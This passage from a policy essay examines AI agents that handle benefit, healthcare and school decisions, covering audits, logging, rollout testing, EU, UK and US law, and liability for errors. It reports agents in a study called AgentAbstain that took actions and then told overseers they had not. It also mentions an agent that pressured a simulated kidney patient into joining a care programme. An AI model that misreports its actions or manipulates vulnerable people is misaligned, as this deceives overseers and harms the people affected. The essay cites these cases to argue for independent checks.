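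The coded rules got all 225 scenarios right, but this is weak evidence because the correct answers came from the same formal rules. The software also beat all three models on 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside test of legal reasoning. That is better evidence, though Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, the company behind the software. The code must also be correct. Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested language models on turning SNAP and Medicaid policy into code, and Digital Government Hub's summary concludes that people must review the results. Even correct code would wrongly deny benefits if given a doubled income, and MiDAS shows how much harm ordinary software can do when its rules are wrong.

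Several states already let software approve cases but not deny them. According to the USDA memo, Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico automatically process reports from households with no changes to declare. If a report is incomplete or shows a change, the software creates a task for a caseworker. Texas makes a narrow exception. Its bot compares SNAP cases with death records and automatically sends a notice of adverse action to one-person households when the match is perfect. Because the household has only one member, nobody else can lose food benefits as a result, and the notice warns a living person wrongly listed as dead, provided it reaches her.

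An agent that can approve cases but not deny them can still cause eligible families to be denied. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 households qualify for renewal. The agent renews 720 of them, along with 10 that don't qualify, and passes the remaining 270 to caseworkers. Of those 270, 80 qualify. If caseworkers come to assume that every household the agent passes on is ineligible, they will refuse all 80, and one in ten eligible households will lose its benefits. To discourage that assumption, the agency could mix in some cases that the agent would have approved, without telling caseworkers which ones. The agency must also limit how long cases can wait, since families get no food benefits while their applications are pending.

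Under the rule, staff check 270 cases instead of all 1,000, which cuts the cost from $15,000 to about $4,000 at the earlier $15 per review. But the ten wrongly approved households would together receive $5,000 a month they aren't entitled to. The agency could look for these errors by comparing approved cases with wage records after the first payment. Families would then get their money on time, and any debt would stay small.

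Someone also needs to check what the agent actually did. In AgentAbstain, agents acted and then reported that they hadn't in 115 runs, about 2.6% of those where they should have held back. With GPT-5.1, this happened in about one in ten such runs on tasks that could change a record. A check that relied on the agent's report would have missed all of these cases. A separate program should read the saved record, confirm that it matches the approved draft, and look for any other changes.

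The check also needs a separate source of facts. If it uses the same model to read the same pay stub, it may repeat the misreading. Wage records from the employer are a better comparison, even when a few months old.

### What should happen after a decision

A denial notice should give the person enough detail to see what went wrong. If the warehouse worker's notice reads "We counted $4,770 a month, based on a pay stub for $1,100 a week" instead of just "Your income is over the limit," she knows exactly what to dispute. SNAP applicants interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) found the bureaucratic language of decision letters frustrating and wanted the reasons explained. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that the notice is often the only visible explanation of how an agency applied its rules, and describes a system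 that checks the reasons in California's notices against a coded version of those rules. An agency should fill in the figures and the rule from its records, because a language model asked to explain a denial could write a convincing reason unrelated to the actual decision.

Payments should continue during an appeal, as they should during a review. Suppose 1,000 households appeal, each case takes two months, and half of them win. At $500 a month, the state pays $500,000 to the households that lose, some of which it may recover. The 500 households that win avoid going two months without food benefits. This seems a reasonable price, but continuing payments during appeals doesn't help people who never appeal. To protect them, the agency would need to delay the cut until it had made a real attempt to reach them, by more than a message in an online account.

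People also need a way to reach someone with the power to correct the decision. When Utah's prescription agent can't read a patient's pill bottle, the patient gets an email address for technical support, which isn't enough. Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, is trying to use AI to get some people to the right member of staff sooner. The OECD's *AI for responsive social services* (2026) describes the agency's Feedback Escalation system, launched in March 2026. The system combines machine learning, a language model and human oversight to find signs of vulnerability in complaints, including signs that people express only indirectly. For example, someone complaining about a late payment might mention in passing that she is sleeping in her car.

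This is a good use of an imperfect system, because it offers help and doesn't decide anyone's benefits. If the system raises a false alarm, staff look at a complaint sooner than necessary. If it misses someone, that person should be no worse off than before, provided staff keep looking for vulnerability themselves, as Services Australia's complaint-handling guide, *Level 1*, already requires. The agency reports that it now identifies vulnerable people earlier and helps them faster, but the OECD's account gives no figures. The system also can't help people who never complain, who may be the most isolated.

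Logs help an agency correct an error for everyone it affected. Each entry should record the source document, the value the agent read, the rule applied, the model version and the person who gave approval. The surrounding software should write the log, since agents' own accounts leave so much out. If one worker's appeal reveals the misread stub, the agency can search for every case with the same employer and correct them all. Waiting for appeals would leave most of the errors in place. If the agent misread 500 families' stubs and only 0.2% appealed, the rate the nH Predict lawsuit alleges for patients, the agency would hear from one family. Detailed logs also create another store of private information, so the agency has to restrict who can read them and eventually delete them.

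New agents should start with small groups, such as the small counties that Amanda Renteria of Code for America suggested to Axios. Utah's prescription pilot similarly reduces doctors' checks in phases. But a small trial could easily miss a modest fault. In a county that normally refuses 10% of its 2,000 monthly renewals, a rise to 20% would mean 200 extra refusals a month, but a rise to 11% would mean only 20, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise, a state would need to compare about 15,000 cases handled with the agent and 15,000 without it. It should therefore keep comparing them as it expands to more counties.

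Statewide alarms for sudden drops in eligibility can miss faults that affect only some people. Suppose a state handles 100,000 renewals, including 500 from families who work for one large employer, and the agent misreads all of that employer's pay stubs. The refusal rate among those families would rise from 10% to nearly 100%, but the statewide rate would rise only from 10% to about 10.5%. Separate alarms for different employers, pay schedules, languages and counties would make the problem obvious. The alarms should also count unfinished and long-delayed applications, which a refusal rate leaves out.

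### When safeguards shut people out

Agents that help people apply can also overwhelm agencies with requests. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 possible cases from 11 countries, using language models to search for cases and a person to check each one. They included a case only if officials or another reputable source had blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. In 87% of the cases, people had used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Nine cases involved benefits and social protection.

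Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. These cases don't prove that AI caused the surges, because only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time and some of the increases started before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain so far moderate.

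They are more worried about how governments will respond. Governments can reduce demand within weeks by charging a fee, requiring an office visit or closing an online form, whereas redesigning a service can take years. Governments had already added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests.

These measures can also stop people with legitimate claims. A company that takes a share of successful claims can easily pay a $20 fee, but a parent with $12 in her account can't. Many places prohibit fees for welfare applications, so benefits offices may turn to other obstacles. An office visit is hardest for people who are disabled, have no car or can't take time off work. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software, no longer do so reliably, but they still slow down people with poor eyesight. A limit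 on repeat applications would hurt families who apply again because the office lost their first form.

Some of the extra demand may also come from eligible people who had previously given up. If a government budgeted for only some eligible people to claim, the increase could be expensive even if every application were correct. Adding obstacles would then save money by keeping out people who are entitled to help, wrongfully denying them that help without any agent rejecting their claims.

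Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments work out which services are most exposed, clarify which responses are legal, and build digital identity checks into the services most at risk. Identity checks make mass submissions harder and allow an agency to fill in facts it already has. But the *Advocate Online Application Review Toolkit* (2022), a guide linked to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, warns that requiring people to register and prove their identity before they apply can keep them from applying. A SNAP office could instead let people file the minimum application first and verify their identity afterwards, by phone if necessary.

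Forms with fixed fields would prevent 4,000-page submissions without charging anyone, though they need a space for circumstances the fields don't cover. More automatic renewals, like those in Medicaid, would reduce the work further, because neither the family nor its agent would have to send anything.

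## What does the law require?

The law requires few of the safeguards above. Most existing rules restrict institutions that refuse people something, and many require a person to take part in the refusal. These rules mostly don't cover agents that work for clients.

| Agent's action | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a benefit | Limits on solely automated decisions now; AI Act duties from December 2027 | Allowed with safeguards, but stricter if the decision uses health data | State staff must decide SNAP eligibility, and AI needs federal approval |
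| Refusing to pay for treatment | Limits on solely automated decisions; AI Act duties mainly for public bodies | Strict limits, because the decision uses health data | A clinician must review many denials |
| Giving a final grade | Limits on solely automated decisions if the grade matters enough; AI Act duties from December 2027 | Allowed with safeguards | Almost no federal limits |

### Europe's delayed duties

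The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, cut, end or reclaim them. In education, they include systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, set the level of education they can get, or watch for cheating. Evaluation counts even if it only steers what a pupil learns next, so an adaptive tutor that gives no grades could still be high-risk.

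The EU AI Act covers healthcare less evenly. Annex III includes emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance, but not a private insurer's refusal to pay for a scan. Software that diagnoses or treats patients is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess. An agent that renews prescriptions, like Doctronic's in Utah, would probably be high-risk under this rule.

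A system used for a purpose the EU AI Act lists as high-risk can be exempt if it poses no significant risk and, for example, only prepares material for a person to assess. A tool that sorts uploaded documents might qualify. But the exemption never covers profiling, which includes automatically evaluating someone's finances or health, so an agent that works out a family's income would have trouble qualifying.

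Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the system works, make it suitably accurate and have it log events automatically. They must also design it so that overseers can override or stop it and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. An agency or school that uses the system must assign trained people with the authority to intervene, tell those affected that AI is involved, and keep the logs for at least six months, which is a short time if a family can be underpaid for years without noticing. Public bodies must also assess the likely effects on people's rights before they use the system, and anyone harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

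Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that the first date covers education and the second covers medical devices.

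Public authorities may have even longer for some systems. The 2024 Act gave them until August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes the design first. A benefits office that installs an agent in 2027 might therefore have three years to comply, although replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, so Brussels has only postponed the problem. People who want the protections object to the delay itself, because benefits agents can spread for another year without them. One amendment could help vulnerable people sooner by widening the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For example, an agency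 can't easily check whether its agent treats disabled applicants worse unless it knows which applicants are disabled.

Two relevant bans have applied since February 2025. The first forbids AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The second forbids AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The first ban might not have protected the simulated kidney patient whom an agent wore down until he joined a care programme, because joining may not have caused him significant harm.

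### When a person's signature isn't enough

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Ending a benefit clearly has such effects. A final exam grade probably does too, but a mark on a practice quiz doesn't.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Benefits offices mostly rely on the third. Germany, for example, lets social authorities issue fully automated decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Decisions that use health data must meet stricter conditions.

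An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to end a benefit could itself be an automated decision if caseworkers almost always follow it. The Court set no percentage, so it is unclear how often caseworkers would have to disagree with the agent for the decision to count as theirs. The Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify, in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act.

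The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information. An agent that refuses someone a benefit because of their income would therefore face looser rules than one that refuses a disability benefit because of the claimant's medical records.

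The change may matter less for British benefits than it seems, because the Social Security Act 1998 already let a computer make benefit decisions if an official was responsible for its operation. That rule makes a named person answerable for the computer, but it doesn't require them to look at any particular case.

### Who may decide a SNAP case?

The main US limit on AI agents in SNAP, the federal food assistance program, comes from a staffing rule first issued in 1978. States must use civil servants hired under a merit system to interview applicants and certify them as eligible. The current text, in the eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements*, bars volunteers and other outsiders from doing either, with exceptions for disaster victims, rural Alaska and some households that receive federal disability or old-age payments. Outsiders may still help people apply and gather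 their documents.

The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees SNAP, broadly interprets the work reserved for state employees. That work includes setting the benefit amount and making any change to a case that may affect eligibility. An AI agent that overwrites an income figure in the official file would therefore seem to be doing a state employee's job, even if it never issues a decision.

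In a February 2025 memo, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service distinguishes bots that follow fixed rules from anything more advanced. States can introduce the kinds of bot listed in the memo after notifying the agency, but they need its approval before using AI. They also need approval for tools that flag cases for extra review, which appears to include those in Michigan and Nevada. A state must explain how the tool will affect access to SNAP, privacy and the work of its staff, how it will limit bias, and how it will monitor accuracy. It must also describe how it will audit the tool's individual actions when someone appeals.

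That last requirement suits agents unusually well, but the memo is non-binding guidance. A state that wanted an agent to certify households by itself would also need an exemption from the staffing rule, probably through a waiver or an agency-approved trial.

The staffing rule may be weakening. In March 2025, the federal personnel office advised that states could generally choose their own staffing methods unless another law prevented it. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) says the agency is still reviewing what this means for SNAP, and invites states to propose trials in which other staff certify households. The NC Department of Health and Human Services' *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025) says that staff hired on merit by one county, or retired from one, may be able to do the full job in another through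 a contract agency, but it doesn't extend this to Medicaid decisions.

These changes concern people, not software, but they could affect how a state supervises an agent. If contractors are allowed to certify households, the company that sells the agent could also employ the people who approve the agent's work. Utah's prescription pilot had the same conflict of interest.

### Federal agencies, insurers and schools

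A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) requires federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. This broadly means AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as a ruling on federal disability benefits. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and give those affected a way to appeal. If an agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system.

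According to Brookings, agencies had until April 2026 to comply with the memorandum or shut such systems down. The website PolicyRisk listed it as still in force in May 2026. The memorandum binds federal agencies but not the states, which decide SNAP and Medicaid cases, so it doesn't cover most of the benefits agents described here.

US rules on health insurance focus on denials. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans at issue in the nH Predict lawsuit, require insurers to judge whether care is necessary from the individual patient's circumstances and to have a suitable clinician review any denial made on medical grounds. Medicare officials added in 2024 that a plan can't end nursing care just because an algorithm predicted that the patient would no longer need it.

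California has applied similar limits to the health plans it regulates since January 2025. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, SB 1120, requires AI tools to consider the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups. Only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant area can refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers can still automate approvals, much like the arrangement that suits food benefits. But most Americans with insurance through work are in plans their employers fund themselves, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

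Requiring a clinician to make the decision also does little if the clinician hardly looks at the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals over two months, using software that grouped claims for them. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. A European court could ask whether such a review was meaningful. It is less clear whether the review would satisfy an American rule that requires only a clinician's decision.

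American pupils have the least protection. Federal law lets parents ask a school to correct an inaccurate record. Parents could use this right if an agent typed 58 for a pupil who had earned 85, but they generally can't use it to argue that an essay deserved a better mark. A few states have started to regulate the use of AI in teaching. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred community colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction for a course.

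### Who pays for the mistake?

When a state's AI agent wrongly cuts a family's food benefits, the state owes the family the lost benefits. The eCFR's *Restoration of lost benefits* requires states to restore SNAP benefits lost through their own errors, but usually for no more than 12 months. States can reclaim overpayments going back up to six years under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

Suppose a state pays one family $80 a month too little for three years, and another $80 too much. The first family can usually recover only $960 of the $2,880 it lost. The second may have to repay the full $2,880, even if the state made the mistake.

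Two 2025 decisions published by the State of New Jersey show how little fault can matter when someone is overpaid. In one, a household misreported its income and received $6,464 too much. The final decision found the error unintentional but still ordered repayment. In the other, an agency was slow to record a woman's new address and overpaid her $6,466.69. The judge found that she had to repay it "regardless of fault".

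The eCFR's *Negligence or fraud* also lets the federal government make a state pay for negligence or fraud in certifying households. That gives states a reason to supervise their agents, but the money goes to the federal government, not the households.

Professionals remain legally responsible for much of what they sign. A US doctor who approves an AI agent's dangerous prescription can generally be sued for malpractice if a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the problem. Teachers face much less legal risk because US courts have mostly refused to hear negligence claims about poor teaching.

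An organisation can't usually avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline might try to recover its loss from the chatbot's supplier, but that would depend on their contract.

Suing a supplier directly is harder, especially when the loss is purely financial. A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss, so a patient injured by a defective prescribing agent could claim under it, but a family that lost three months of food benefits couldn't. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal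 on AI liability. US negligence law also tends to exclude purely financial losses, with many exceptions.

### When the client's own agent gets her income wrong

The neighbour who earns too much for SNAP makes $1,100 a week, or about $4,770 a month. Her consumer agent treats her weekly pay stub as covering two weeks and enters $2,380 as her monthly income. She skims the form and signs it. The state pays her $400 a month for ten months before it discovers the mistake, an overpayment of $4,000.

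The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires an adult in the household to certify under penalty of perjury that the application is true. If a number in it is wrong, she has committed perjury only if she knew it was false. The state can treat the error as an intentional violation, which brings a 12-month ban for a first offence, only if it has clear and convincing evidence that she meant to mislead it. Her AI agent's log could help her if it shows where the number came from.

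She would owe the $4,000 anyway. Federal law makes every adult in the household "jointly and severally liable", in the text reproduced by OMB.report, so the state can pursue any one of them for the whole sum. If her 19-year-old son lives with her, he could owe it too, even if he never saw the application.

If her hours later fall and she qualifies for $300 a month, the 2011 rules let the state take 10% of that for an unintentional error. At $30 a month, she would need more than 11 years to clear the debt. For an intentional violation, the state would take 20% and recover the debt in under six years. The state may forgive part of a debt that a household can't repay within three years, but doesn't have to.

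A human helper who had made the same mistake might share the debt. The West Virginia OIG quotes wording in a hearing decision that makes anyone connected to the household, such as an authorised representative, responsible for an overpayment they actually cause. The State of Wisconsin gives the example of Nick, who supplies wrong information while acting for Pat and has to repay the money along with Pat.

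An AI agent can't share liability for the debt, but its maker might arguably have to if the company had named itself as the applicant's representative, as Intuit did in 2015. A company that follows Propel's advice and only assists applicants would have a much better defence. The neighbour could still sue, but with $4,000 at stake, a lawyer would probably cost more than she could win, and the terms of service may cap her damages.

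European law wouldn't clearly help her either. The AI Act's high-risk list covers systems used by or for public authorities to judge eligibility, so it leaves out an agent the applicant uses herself. Article 22 of the GDPR would let her challenge an automated decision by the agency, but it doesn't make her agent's maker pay for a false figure.

The opposite mistake may be worse for a family. Suppose the warehouse worker's own agent reports double her actual income and the state ends her benefits. The state has a duty to restore benefits lost through its own errors, but this error looks like hers. She has 90 days to ask for a hearing, and her best argument would be that the state had her pay stub and should have read it. The state may first offer a less formal meeting, which an eligibility supervisor or the agency's director must attend, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2025).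 That could fix a misread stub quickly. But because the mistake happened at a renewal, her old benefits wouldn't normally continue after the approved period ended, even if she appealed at once.

States could reduce this gap by requiring companies whose agents prepare applications to register, keep logs and cover losses their software causes. Some companies would pass the cost on to users or stop offering the service, which would hurt people who can't manage the forms alone. Even so, the company, unlike the applicant, can test its agent on thousands of pay stubs and insure itself against the errors.

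### One decision or thirty small steps?

Article 22, the staffing rule and the laws on insurers all focus mainly on the decision itself, and there are good reasons to keep that focus. Wrongly denying a family food benefits does the same harm whether the denial came from one calculation or thirty agent actions. Rules about outcomes also stay useful when the technology changes. The staffing rule is almost fifty years old and still limits what an AI agent can do. If the law required approval or an explanation for every click, offices would slow down and reviewers would stop reading.

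Courts can also look beyond who formally made a decision to what determined it, as the EU's top court did in *SCHUFA*. The AI Act regulates the whole system, including its logs and testing, so its rules don't depend on identifying a single decisive step.

An agent can arguably determine the result before anyone makes what the law would call a decision. It might choose paperless notices, skip a question about child care and guess the rent. Choosing paperless notices has no legal effect by itself, but it could cause a family to miss an appeal deadline. If a caseworker then approves the file, a human has made the decision, but based on facts the agent selected. If each step looks like preparation, a supplier could also argue that the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks covers its agent.

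Rystrøm and colleagues' argument for monitoring agents while they run supports this second view, but the law doesn't necessarily need a separate right for every step. The SNAP guidance is a more practical model. Under it, only state staff may make changes that could affect eligibility, wherever in the process those changes occur, and states should be able to audit the software's individual actions when someone appeals. Lawmakers could make both requirements binding and extend them to clinics and schools. They would still need a different rule for consumer agents, whose logs belong to a company that neither the applicant nor the state controls.
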